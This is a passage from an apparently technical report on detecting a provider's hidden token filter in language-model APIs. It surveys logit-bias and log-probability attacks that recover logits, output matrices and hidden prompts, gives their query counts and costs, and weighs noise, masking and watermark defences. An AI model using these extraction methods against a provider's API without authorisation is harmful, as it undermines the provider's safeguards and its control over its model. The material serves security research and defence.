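In both cases, the mass calculated from B includes everything that the filter and truncation removed. When truncation comes first, an observer with a reference can work out how much each removed. Top-p sampling at 0.8 alone would have removed C, D and E, with a total probability of 0.190, so the filter must have removed the remaining 0.592. When the mask comes first, the observer can't tell whether the filter or truncation removed E, as explained earlier. Without a reference, neither result looks suspicious, because B could also have a probability of 1 at a step where the model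 was certain.

vLLM applies a filter that can change the top token before it truncates, so it would leave B, C and D. A provider that reversed the order could run out of tokens. At p = 0.5, truncation keeps only A, and the mask then removes it. The server would need some fallback, and an error message or an odd choice of token at that point could reveal the filter.

If the server truncates first, a user who can set p can also recover unfiltered probabilities. In the example, C enters the set of permitted tokens when p rises above 0.810, and D enters when it rises above 0.890. The difference, 0.080, is C's unfiltered probability. With top-p sampling switched off, the API would report C's filtered probability, 0.197. The two values give a suppressed mass of about 0.59 without any outside reference. If the server masks first, C and D enter at 0.534 and 0.731 instead, and the difference is just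 C's filtered probability.

Top-k sampling has a similar weakness. If a user limits sampling to the ten most likely tokens and the API reports only nine with a nonzero probability, the filter has removed one of the ten. If the server had applied the filter before selecting the ten, the next most likely token would have taken the removed token's place. These conclusions are derived from the order of operations. Carlini and colleagues suggested more generally that letting users freely adjust temperature and top-k could leak logits over a series of queries, but left this to future work.

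### How logit bias defeated short lists

Until 2024, users of some APIs could use logit bias to get around the limit on how many tokens the API lists. A user who adds a known amount to a token's logit can push that token onto the list, read its log-probability, and subtract the amount. This works only if the API records its log-probabilities after adding the bias.

In the five-token example without a filter, a user can find E's log-probability from an API that returns two tokens by adding a bias of 10 to E. The list then shows E at −0.001 and A at −7.001. E is 7 above A, so without the bias it would be 3 below A. A's unbiased log-probability is −0.524, so E's is −3.524.

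Token A serves as the reference, and the user can raise several other tokens in the same request. An API that returns k tokens therefore reveals k − 1 new values per request, and recovering the full distribution over v tokens takes $v/(k-1)$ requests. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and five tokens returned per request, that is 25,000 requests.

The reference token isn't strictly necessary. Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, shows how to recover a token's original probability $p$ from its biased probability $p'$ and the bias $b$ alone:

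$$p = \frac{e^{-b}p'}{1 - p' + e^{-b}p'}$$

Extending this to k tokens at once reduces the number of requests to $v/k$, or 20,000. But Finlayson and colleagues found that this faster method is numerically unstable. The answer depends on $1 - p'$, and a large bias brings $p'$ so close to 1 that rounding loses the difference. For E, $1 - p'$ is about 0.0015 with a bias of 10 and about 10⁻⁴² with a bias of 100.

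A user who wants only the likely tokens can instead lower the probabilities of the tokens already known. With a bias of −100 on A and B, the two-token list shows C and D at 0.422 each. The bias is effectively a hard mask with a known suppressed mass of 0.810, so multiplying 0.422 by the remaining 0.190 gives the original probability of each token, 0.080.

### Recovering scores from the chosen token alone

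Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, showed that logit bias can reveal the distribution even if the API returns no log-probabilities. The user requests greedy decoding and searches for the smallest bias that makes the model output a given token. That bias equals the difference between the highest logit and the token's own logit.

For E, a bias of 2 is too small and a bias of 4 is enough, so the distance lies between 2 and 4. Each further request halves the remaining range by testing its midpoint. Twenty more requests would narrow the range to about two millionths. The user has to repeat the search for every token in the vocabulary, but the searches are independent and can run at the same time.

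Morris and colleagues tested this on a simulated API, running their own copy of Llama 2. They needed fewer requests to recover useful information than to estimate the probabilities from random samples, because unlikely tokens almost never appear in a sample.

They wanted the distribution so they could reconstruct hidden prompts, and they also tested whether truncating it prevented this. Both top-k and top-p truncation made the reconstructions worse, and the attack needed almost the whole distribution to work well. Clues to a hidden prompt are apparently spread over thousands of unlikely tokens. A suppressed token that would otherwise have appeared in the text is near the top of the distribution, so truncation may hide a prompt much better than it hides a filter.

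### Precision and cost

Carlini and colleagues developed faster versions for several kinds of API and measured how closely the recovered logits matched the true ones.

| What the API returns | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Compare four tokens with a reference | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top five log-probabilities | Recover five tokens without a reference | 0.64 | 11.5 |
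| Top log-probability only | Lower one token's logit by 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token only | Most efficient search over many tokens | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Recovering five values per request should have been the fastest method, but it often required solving equations that were sensitive to small errors, and the researchers had to repeat requests with a different bias.

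The method that uses only one returned log-probability measures how much the top token's probability rises when the user lowers the target token's logit by 1, so the API never has to return the target itself. Lowering E's logit by 1 raises A's log-probability from −0.524 to −0.505, from which the user can calculate E's original probability of 0.029. An observer who compares B's probability before and after a mask uses the same principle, that one token's rise reveals another token's probability. The estimate is less precise for a very unlikely token because the rise is tiny.

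With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used the reference-token method against five of the company's models, assuming no prior knowledge of the models' parameters. At the time, OpenAI's API let a user bias up to 300 tokens at once.

| Model | Cost to find the hidden state's size | Cost to recover the output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
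| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. The researchers recovered the full output matrix only for ada and babbage, to protect the other models, and deleted the data afterwards.

Finlayson and colleagues, who discovered the attack independently, also had to handle OpenAI's API returning slightly different distributions for identical requests. They left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every request. The gap between those tokens' log-probabilities differs from one version of the distribution to another, so they could use it to identify which version a response came from. Reserving two places on the list for these tokens raises the number of requests needed. With four versions and lists of five tokens, they estimated that obtaining one full output would take 133,000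 requests and that obtaining the model image would cost $2,724.

Their table also lists the search by Morris and colleagues at 800,000 requests per output, or eight per token. That seems too low for the precision they assume. Narrowing a range of 100 down to a millionth takes about 27 halvings per token, or 2.7 million requests per output. They appear to have used a base-10 logarithm where a binary search needs base 2.

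Once the observer has the model image, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each new output takes only about 800 requests. Their other estimates imply a price of less than half a cent for those requests.

### Logit bias on a filtered model

These attacks recover the scores that the interface exposes, so they do not undo a filter that acts before those scores are exposed. If a hard mask has set A's logit to minus infinity, adding a bias of 100 leaves it at minus infinity. If the filter instead subtracted 4 from A's logit, the attacks would recover −1 rather than the original 3.

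The exception is a large finite penalty, which can look like a hard mask but can be reversed. Suppose a provider suppresses A by adding −100 to its logit, as a user can with OpenAI's logit bias. If the server adds the user's bias to the provider's, the user can restore A's original score by requesting +100. The provider can prevent this by using minus infinity, or by applying its own filter after the user's bias.

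Logit bias can reveal which tokens a filter removed, even if the filter uses a hard mask. A bias of 100 should bring almost any available token to the top of the list, so a token that fails to appear has probably been masked. If the API returns the top 20 tokens, an observer could bias 20 at a time and test a vocabulary of 100,000 in 5,000 requests, without a reference distribution. The provider might always block some of the missing tokens, such as special tokens, so the observer would need to repeat the test on an unrelated prompt to identify them.

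Logit bias also lets an observer use the model image for reconstruction when the API returns only a short list. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the observer needs log-probabilities for a reference token and 4,096 others. Each list of 20 includes the reference token and 19 new ones, so 216 requests are enough if the values determine the hidden state. The observer can then calculate A's original logit from the surviving ones, provided the filter left A visible in the outputs used to find the image.

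This last step combines published methods from Carlini and colleagues and from Finlayson and colleagues. Both teams wanted to learn about the model itself, and neither tried the combination on a filtered model, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well it would work against a real filter.

### How OpenAI and Google changed their APIs

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies in December 2023. After a standard 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited how users could combine log-probabilities with logit bias. This made the attack much more expensive but still possible, since a user can search with only logit bias and the chosen tokens. Providers that had never offered logit bias, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable.

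Until 2023, OpenAI's API could also return log-probabilities for the tokens of a prompt, so one request could collect values at many positions. Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI removed the combination of options that allowed this.

Users soon noticed the March change. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that logit bias still affected which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. The user dated the change to March 3, as the researchers do. This is stronger evidence than the earlier forum test, where the bias might not have been working at all, because this user saw it affect the output.

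For example, in a later thread, *Logit_bias not working as expected*, one user had added a bias to make the model answer "B". The model did so, even though "The" and "Option" were listed as more likely in the returned log-probabilities. Another contributor pointed out that the bias had worked, since the model answered "B". A provider's filter can produce the same kind of mismatch, but the user wouldn't know its cause.

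A change made to protect the model's parameters may therefore have made some filters easier to see. Suppose a provider applies its filter and the user's bias at the same stage. If the provider starts recording log-probabilities before that stage instead of after it, to exclude the user's bias, it excludes the filter too, and A reappears on the list, as it could when a provider moved to vLLM's new engine. A provider could avoid this by filtering first, then recording the values, then adding the user's bias. Nothing published shows which order OpenAI would use for a content filter.

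OpenAI still documents logit bias on its help page, but Google's Gemini API seems to have lacked it. When a user asked for it in *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone promised to pass the idea on as a feature request. A user in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* described almost a year of inconsistent access to log-probabilities, which sometimes worked only through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. An observer who depends on Google's log-probability lists may therefore lose them for reasons unrelated to filters.

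### What rounding reveals

The older attacks recover only the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor which token ranks first after a bias is added, so in exact arithmetic no number of requests could detect the shift. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) shows that rounding can expose this shared shift through the chosen tokens alone.

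A 32-bit number has a fixed number of significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. Neighbouring numbers are 2⁻¹⁹ apart just below 32 and 2⁻¹⁸ apart just above it. A tiny difference between two scores that is preserved below 32 may therefore be lost above it.

Chen and Gong's example starts with two logits, 30 and 28, and compares them with a second pair, 29.875 and 27.875. Both logits in the second pair are lower by 0.125, so the two pairs have identical probabilities. The user adds 2 to the first logit of each pair, and 4 plus a tiny amount (3 × 2⁻²¹) to the second.

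| Original logits | First score after the bias | Second score after the bias and rounding | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 28 | 32 | 32 | First, if it wins ties |
| 29.875 and 27.875 | 31.875 | 31.875 + 2⁻¹⁹ | Second |

In exact arithmetic, the second token would score higher by the same tiny amount both times. Rounding removes this difference only when the scores reach 32, so the token the server picks reveals which pair of logits it started from.

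The attack can recover two logits exactly, along with the rule for breaking ties between them, by repeating such comparisons around a power of two. This takes at most 52 requests, including two to select the tokens. The result is guaranteed only if the server always picks the highest-scoring token, uses the same arithmetic and tie-breaking order every time, and produces identical scores for identical prompts. The user must also know roughly where the logits lie.

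If the user already knows all the differences between logits, one exact logit is enough to determine the rest. Finding the differences still takes most of the token choices. In a demonstration on a very small model with a vocabulary of 512, finding the exact logit took less than 2% of the about 14,300 token choices needed for each prompt.

Chen and Gong tested the method on 11 open models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters, using 64 prompts for each. With a single preset range for each model's logits, it succeeded in 504 of 704 cases, including every case in which the logits lay in that range. When the logits fell outside it, the method gave 103 wrong answers and left 97 cases unresolved. A more flexible version, which they ran on saved logits, searched several ranges and tried different pairs of tokens. It succeeded in 632 cases and gave no wrong answers.

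They also ran the flexible version through three serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, with a small Qwen model. It succeeded on all 128 prompts in each program. It averaged about 119 requests per prompt, more than the 52 because it had to search for the right range. They controlled all of these servers and did not test any commercial API.

Recovering logits from a commercial server would be harder because it processes many customers' prompts together, and batch size affects rounding. When Chen and Gong changed the batch size from one to four, the recovered logits differed for 15 of 16 prompts, even though each result was correct for its own batch size. A user who can't control the batch size might not have stable logits to recover.

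An exact logit adds only limited information about a filter. In the five-token example with A masked, suppose the observer learns that B's logit is exactly 2. B's filtered log-probability is −0.627, so the exponentials of the surviving logits must sum to $e^{2.627}$, or about 13.8. The original sum also included 20.1 for A, but the observer cannot calculate that amount from the survivors' sum. An exact logit could reveal a filter that shifts all the scores equally, but such a filter would not suppress any token.

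To fix this, Chen and Gong propose subtracting the highest logit from every logit before adding any bias. Both pairs in the example then become 0 and −2, so later requests return the same answers for both. In a test of 38,968 comparisons between sets of logits that differed only by a shared amount, the unprotected server gave different answers 2,578 times. Subtracting the maximum before adding the bias eliminated all of these differences, while subtracting it afterwards eliminated none.

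The fix had almost no effect on ordinary use. It left the chosen token unchanged in all 9,216 tests with random biases. When the researchers set the bias to make two tokens' scores almost equal, the fix changed 369 of 3,168 choices, but in all 369 the unprotected server had rounded the top scores to an exact tie.

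## Do random masking and noise hide the difference?

If A is missing from a list it should top, the gap is suspicious because such gaps are otherwise rare. A provider could make gaps common by masking tokens at random, or add noise to the returned values so that B's rise from 0.218 to 0.534 is hard to measure. How well either method works depends on what the server randomises and how often it draws new random values.

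| Design | What the server does | Does it change the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh masking | Hides some returned values, choosing anew for each request | No |
| Fixed masking | Hides a selection that depends on the prompt, so repeating the prompt repeats the gaps | No |
| Decoys | Masks harmless tokens during generation, along with the ones it wants to suppress | Yes |
| Noise | Adds random amounts to the scores or the returned values | Only if it acts before the server draws a token |

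The figures for masking below are derivations from probability theory, not measurements on a real API.

### Fresh masking

Suppose the filter masks A, and the API returns processed log-probabilities but hides each one at random with probability 0.5. One response might list C and E and omit A, B and D, so the observer can't tell which of the three the filter masked. But an unsuppressed token has only a 0.5¹⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of staying hidden through ten independent requests. After ten requests, the observer has almost certainly seen B, C, D and E, and has never seen A.

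A larger vocabulary requires slightly more requests. With 100,000 tokens, the expected number of unsuppressed tokens that stay hidden by chance is about 98 after ten requests and about 0.1 after 20.

The observer may be able to tell that A is suppressed before it has been missing from many responses, because the filtered probabilities of B, C, D and E add up to 1. Once all four have appeared, no probability is left for A, and five requests are enough to see all four 88% of the time. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) analyses this effect for short lists. If an API returns properly normalised log-probabilities, the uncertainty about the hidden entries shrinks to their total probability, which the observer can calculate from the visible ones. A provider could prevent this calculation by rescaling the visible values in each response,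 but their ratios would still be correct.

Fresh masking also leaves the visible values exact. An observer with a reference distribution can calculate the suppressed mass from a single surviving token, and each response has a 94% chance of showing at least one of the four surviving tokens. If the API covers the whole vocabulary, about 50,000 values remain visible per request, far more than the 4,097 needed to reconstruct A from the model image.

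If the API returns raw log-probabilities, fresh masking merely delays the observer. A's value of −0.524 appears in half of the responses.

### Decoys

Decoys are harder to dismiss because the server really does exclude them. Suppose that, at each step, the server masks every harmless token with a probability of 10%, and that the observer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the filter suppresses a particular token. If the filter always masks its targets, Bayes' rule gives the probability after $n$ independent absences:

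$$P(\text{suppressed} \mid n \text{ absences}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1^n}$$

Each absence multiplies the odds by ten. One appearance brings the probability to zero.

| Independent absences | Decoys masked 10% of the time | Decoys masked 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 4% |
| 3 | 91% | 7% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 24% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 91% |

The number of absences an observer needs also depends on the starting probability. An observer who scans a vocabulary of 100,000 for one suppressed token should start at 0.001% rather than 1%. With decoys at 10%, the observer then needs five absences to reach 50% and seven to reach 99%.

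At any single step, decoys hide which of the missing tokens the provider meant to suppress. An observer comparing the output with an unfiltered list of the 20 most likely tokens would expect about two to be missing by chance, so one more missing token would prove little. The observer could still use the mass formula to calculate the total probability of everything the server masked, and the unfiltered list to find each missing token's share.

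Random masking makes the text worse. If the server masks each token 10% of the time, greedy decoding loses its first choice about 20 times in a 200-token response, or about 100 times if the server masks half the vocabulary.

Some watermarks already mask tokens at random. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) analyses a scheme in which the server randomly divides the vocabulary into a red and a green list at each step and draws only from the green list, which hard-masks the red list. If a provider used such a watermark, the tokens its content filter suppressed could be hard to distinguish from those the watermark masked.

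*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also describes a softer version that adds a fixed amount to the green tokens' logits and leaves the red ones available. The model can still choose a red token when it is confident, so text quality drops less. But decoys penalized this way don't hide a hard mask well. If the server lowers the decoys' logits by 2 and sets A's to minus infinity, A is the only token with zero probability. To make A look like the decoys, the provider would have to lower its logit by 2 as well, and the server would then draw A about 16% of the time.

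### Masks that stay the same for each prompt

A provider can prevent users from learning more by repeating a prompt if it chooses the mask using the prompt and a secret key. The same prompt then always gets the same mask, so a hundred requests provide no more evidence than one. *ADS-C* (2026), which describes a defence for classifiers, takes this approach because repeated queries can undo any randomness that changes with each query. It also notes a drawback: the defence always degrades results for the same inputs. If the mask removes a harmless word from a prompt's answer, that word stays removed however often the user asks.

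The server must also apply the mask consistently. *QuerySnout* (2022), a study of attacks on systems that answer questions about private databases, notes that most real systems return the same answer to the same query by seeding their noise or storing earlier answers. This protection can fail if the store doesn't work or if different copies of the system use different seeds. A language model provider with several data centres could make the same mistake, which would let an observer collect a new mask from each one.

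Even with a consistent mask, an observer can reword the question, add an irrelevant sentence or change the punctuation, and each version should get a new mask. If the filter responds to the topic, it will suppress A every time, while the gaps from random masking will change. Three such prompts would supply the three independent absences that raise the probability from 1% to 91%. The prompts have to keep A likely and the filter active, because A's absence isn't evidence of filtering if A wouldn't have been listed anyway.

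Database researchers met the same problem with "sticky" noise, which stays the same when somebody repeats a query. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) describes attacks on Diffix, a system that used sticky noise, including one that used logically equivalent queries to get different noise. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) explains that noise tied to a whole query fails when an attacker adds a condition that doesn't change the result. Diffix's designers instead gave each condition its own layer of noise, so an extra condition added a layer without replacing the others. They also restricted how users could write queries, which made each query's meaning clear. A provider can't easily do the same for prompts, because ordinary language allows endless rewording.

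The 91% figure depends on the masks being independent. Suppose each later prompt has a 50% chance of reusing the first prompt's mask and otherwise gets a new one. A harmless token that was missing the first time then has a 55% chance of being missing each later time. The chance of a harmless token being missing all three times is $0.1 \times 0.55^2$, or about 3%, so three absences would raise the probability of suppression only to 25%. If all three prompts share a mask, the second and third absences provide no new evidence, and the probability stays at 9%.

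A provider could use this by choosing the mask based on the question's topic instead of its exact wording. Every question about a given novel would then have the same decoys, so rewording the question wouldn't help. This would be the most effective form of random masking, but also the most noticeable to ordinary users, because some harmless words would never appear in answers about that novel.

Choosing the mask from the last few tokens is less effective. An observer can change this ending to get a new mask, or keep it fixed and vary the earlier text to study the same mask. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a production model, describes a watermark test based on this idea. The auditor combines many openings with many endings and measures how the probability of a chosen token shifts in each combination. If a hidden list depends on the ending, some endings will lower the token's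 probability regardless of the opening, while others never will.

A content filter should produce a different pattern, removing A whenever the topic calls for it, whatever the ending. According to the audit, models also have natural preferences that vary with the context, and some can't be told apart from a watermark. A large natural dip in a token's probability could push it off a short list and look like suppression. A list that covers the whole vocabulary would avoid this confusion, because a natural dip never reaches zero.

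### Fresh noise and fixed noise

Noise doesn't conceal a hard mask when the API returns the whole vocabulary, since minus infinity plus any finite number is still minus infinity. It makes the suppressed mass and any logit offset harder to measure. Suppose the server adds fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each returned log-probability. Masking A raises B's log-probability by 0.897, which one noisy value can't reliably show. Averaging over $M$ requests reduces the error to $1/\sqrt{M}$:

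| Requests averaged | Remaining error in B's log-probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With 100 requests, the rise is about nine times the error. If the filter instead masks a token with a probability of 0.01, the other log-probabilities rise by only 0.01, and it takes 40,000 requests to reduce the error to half of that rise. Fresh noise can therefore hide the removal of a small amount of probability, but a filter that changes the text usually removes a large amount.

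Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, proved that no method of combining repeated noisy logits has a smaller worst-case error than the plain average. They express the strength of the noise as

$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{S^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $S$ is the model's typical gap between its two highest logits. To reduce the strength from $v$ to a usable level $v_{\text{use}}$, an observer needs at least $v/v_{\text{use}}$ requests for each input. Going from 1 to 0.01 takes 100. The proof covers the recovery of one input's logits from repeats of that input. It doesn't cover an attacker who learns from many different inputs, and an observer who only wants to know whether a filter acted may need less precision.

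Wang and colleagues designed the noise to stop people from training a copy of a model on its outputs. They add it only for accounts that look suspicious, and other customers receive exact values. An observer looking for a filter could therefore read the exact values from a second account that hasn't attracted suspicion.

Noise that is fixed for each prompt doesn't average out over repeated requests. Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker must instead find near-duplicate inputs that give almost the same logits but receive independent noise. For a language model, this means rewording the prompt again, which adds error because the logits also change slightly.

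Fixed noise has two further weaknesses, which follow from the formulas for comparing distributions. The first is that a hard mask raises the log-probabilities of all surviving tokens by the same amount, so averaging across tokens can reveal the rise. Suppose a filtered list and an exact reference share 19 tokens, and the server chose the list before adding independent noise to each value. Averaging the 19 changes in a single response reduces the error from 1 to 0.23, which makes the rise of 0.897 clearly visible. Averaging works less well if the server adds the noise to the logits before the softmax, because the softmax then also shifts all the values by the same random amount, which averaging across tokens can't remove.

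The other weakness is that fixed noise cancels when an observer subtracts values saved before the provider installed the filter. If the key hasn't changed, the same prompt gets the same noise before and after, and the difference in B's log-probability is exactly 0.897. The attacks on Diffix also exploited how sticky noise can partly cancel between queries. A provider could change the key when it installs the filter, but each new key gives observers another draw of the noise to average.

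### Noise tested against theft of the output layer

Carlini and colleagues ran preliminary tests of noise as a defence against their own attack on GPT-2, ada and babbage. They added noise to logits they had already recovered, using the same noise whenever a prompt was repeated, and then extracted the output matrix again. More noise makes the extracted matrix less accurate, but also makes the outputs less useful. They plotted the extraction error against the amount of noise without a corresponding measure of usefulness, so the experiment doesn't show how much noise a provider could add while keeping the outputs useful.

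They also tested whether the noise from quantisation is enough to stop the attack, and found that it isn't. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits, the attack found the same hidden dimension with the same number of requests. Rounding the weights changes the output matrix but gives it no extra columns, so the logits should keep their low-dimensional structure. An observer could therefore still use the model image of a quantised model, provided it came from the quantised version.

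*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) tests noise much more thoroughly. The server passes the model's last hidden state and a secret key through a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The server uses that output to generate noise, adds it to the logits and then draws a token. The simplest version adds a fixed boost to the logits of a random selection of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged.

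The researchers collected logits from 10,000 prompts on Mistral-7B, which has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and looked for the usual drop in the singular values. With half the tokens boosted by 0.1, the drop was still clearly visible at 4,096. At 0.5, only a bend in the curve remained, and at 1 or 2 they could find nothing. All the settings in this table stopped the attack, except for the unprotected model:

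| Noise added to Mistral-7B | MMLU accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Overlap with the original top 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78 | 3.40 | 100% |
| +1 on 25% of tokens | 54.61 | 3.73 | 81% |
| +2 on 10% of tokens | 49.52 | 4.47 | 71% |
| +2 on 50% of tokens | 49.28 | 4.49 | 66% |
| +3 on 10% of tokens | 44.75 | 6.43 | 51% |
| Gaussian on 25% of tokens | 55.28 | 3.58 | 85% |
| Gaussian on 50% of tokens | 53.65 | 3.74 | 76% |
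| Softplus, then Gaussian on 25% of tokens | 56.55 | 3.37 | 94% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Perplexity measures how poorly a second model predicts the generated text, so lower is better. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1.

The version in the last row first applies softplus, which compresses low scores but keeps all the scores in order. This distorts the probabilities a great deal but mostly preserves the ranking, which explains why accuracy barely falls. Softplus with a fixed boost instead of Gaussian noise failed against attacks designed for it. Multiplying the logits by random amounts also failed, as did adding noise sorted to match the order of the logits. The sorted noise revealed the hidden dimension even without the logits.

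Boyle and colleagues then tried to average the noise away. Noise drawn independently for each request failed once they averaged around 40 sets of outputs, while noise seeded by the hidden state still held at 50, the most they tested. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the team averaged repeated measurements of the same prompts for the independent noise but had to average different prompts for the seeded noise, since repeats would have been identical. They suspect that mixing prompts weakened the signal as well as the noise. The experiment supports the claim that fixed noise resists repetition, but it doesn't show how well such noise resists near-duplicate prompts.

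Seeding the noise from the hidden state prevents an observer from getting the same noise for many prompts by giving them the same ending. Judging from how pseudorandom functions work, it may cause a different problem on a busy server. Rounding can change the hidden state slightly when the server processes other prompts in the same batch, and a pseudorandom function gives an unrelated result if its input changes at all. The noise would then differ between identical requests, and an observer could average it away. Boyle and colleagues mention a hash of the complete prompt as another possible seed, which would avoid this problem.

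Noise of this kind should obstruct methods of detecting a filter that rely on the model image. An observer could no longer count the dimensions that an auxiliary model adds, or calculate A's original logit from the surviving tokens. But A would still be missing, and someone with a reference would still notice a missing top token, because softplus and Gaussian noise leave 94% of the top 50 tokens the same.

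The fixed boosts are also the closest these experiments come to testing decoys. Adding 2 to the logits of half the tokens has the same effect on the probabilities as subtracting 2 from the other half, which makes those tokens about seven times less likely relative to the rest. The boosts lowered MMLU accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Masking half the tokens completely is a harsher change, so decoys at that rate would probably lower accuracy at least as much.

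### Rewriting the top score

In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence that changes only one token's logit. Their attack tries to recover a company's fine-tuning examples by exploring alternative continuations from steps where the model's top token has a probability below some threshold. To hide these steps, the server picks a random target between the threshold and 1, and raises the top token's logit until the token's probability equals the target.

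The defence doesn't change the text produced by greedy decoding, because the most likely token remains the most likely. Li and colleagues tested the effect on sampling with a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model and a set of programming problems. Most results were within 3% of those without the defence, although they varied more at high temperatures. They measured only usefulness, so the results don't show how often the attack still succeeds. The defence also assumes that the provider knows the attacker's threshold.

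In the five-token example, suppose the filter masks A and the server then raises B's probability from 0.534 to 0.9. C and D fall to 0.042 each, and E to 0.016. An observer who applied the mass formula would get 0.758 instead of 0.592 from B, and a negative number from C. Because these results disagree, the observer can tell that something other than a hard mask has changed the values.

The observer can then undo the change. Compared with the unfiltered distribution, B's log-probability has risen by 1.418, while C's, D's and E's have each fallen by 0.641. If the server raised only the top token, it must have added the difference, 2.059, to B's logit. Subtracting that amount and rescaling brings B back to 0.534 and again gives a suppressed mass of 0.592. Picking a new random target for each request doesn't prevent this, because the observer can repeat the calculation for each response.

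Without a reference, rewriting hides from an observer how confident the filtered model was, and uncertainty at an otherwise predictable step could have been a clue. But if the API reads its values before the filter acts, rewriting makes matters worse for the provider, because it puts A, the suppressed token, at the top of the list with an even higher probability.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get round the defence by sending many one-token requests and estimating the probabilities from the answers. This works if the server samples from the original distribution and rewrites only the probabilities it returns. In their test of usefulness, the rewriting seems to have affected the sampling too, in which case the attacker would recover the rewritten probabilities.

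### Privacy guarantees

Differential privacy formally limits what repeated queries can reveal. In its basic form, it guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews methods that apply such guarantees to a model's predictions instead of its training. They usually combine a model with access to private data and a public model, and move the first model's output towards the public model's until it meets the guarantee.

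Leakage accumulates because every token is a separate release. The simplest accounting adds up the values of $\varepsilon$, so a total of 8 spread over 200 tokens allows 0.04 per token. More queries reduce that share further, and the private model contributes less to each token. More careful accounting can lower the calculated leakage, but a long response still has to divide a fixed total $\varepsilon$ among its tokens.

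These guarantees protect training data. A similar guarantee for a filter would require outputs to be nearly the same whether or not it was active, which conflicts with the filter's purpose of changing the output. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.04, the filter could lower A's probability only from 0.592 to about 0.576. No finite $\varepsilon$ would allow a hard mask, which sets A's probability to zero.

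A provider could still get the guarantee for the returned log-probabilities alone, for example by calculating them with a public model that does not depend on the filter. The log-probabilities would then reveal nothing about what the filter suppresses, but they would no longer describe the model that generated the text. The guarantee would not cover the tokens the server samples.

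## What does the filter still reveal if log-probabilities are withheld?

A provider that withholds log-probabilities still has to return text. OpenAI already withholds them for some models. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes an API error message that log-probabilities are not supported for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. One user still received some from GPT-5.1.

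Each token in a response is sampled from the distribution left after the filter, temperature and truncation are applied. An observer can repeat a request and count how often each token appears, which gives roughly the same probabilities as processed log-probabilities would. Repeated sampling cannot recover the raw log-probabilities. If the server masks A in the five-token example, the observer cannot learn from any number of samples that the model gave A a probability of 0.592.

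### How many draws counting takes

A token with probability $p$ stays out of $n$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the observer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A token with a probability of 0.01 requires 299 draws, and one with a probability of 0.001 requires 2,995. When a token's probability $p$ is small, the required number is close to $3/p$.

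In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) used the same formula to calculate how many attempts it takes to make a model reproduce a passage from its training data. They checked it by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The results matched what the formula predicted from a single request that returned the passage's probability.

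Seeing a token once shows only that the server can sample it. Estimating its probability $p$ takes far more draws, because the standard error of the observed frequency after $n$ draws is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Reducing that error to a tenth of $p$ takes 9,900 draws when $p$ is 0.01 and about 100,000 when $p$ is 0.001. A single returned log-probability gives several digits.

When a filter removes an unlikely token, the token's absence is much easier to notice than the rise in the other tokens' probabilities. In the earlier example, masking a token with a probability of 0.01 raised B's probability from 0.218 to 0.220. It would take about 140,000 draws for that rise to reach twice its standard error, but an observer who knew the masked token's unfiltered probability would need only 299 draws to find its absence suspicious.

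Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens appear sooner. At a temperature of 2, E's probability in the unfiltered example rises from 0.029 to 0.087, and seeing it takes 33 draws instead of 101. Some providers no longer allow this. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message stating that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed, and OpenRouter lists temperature, top-p and top-k among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

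### When a missing token is evidence

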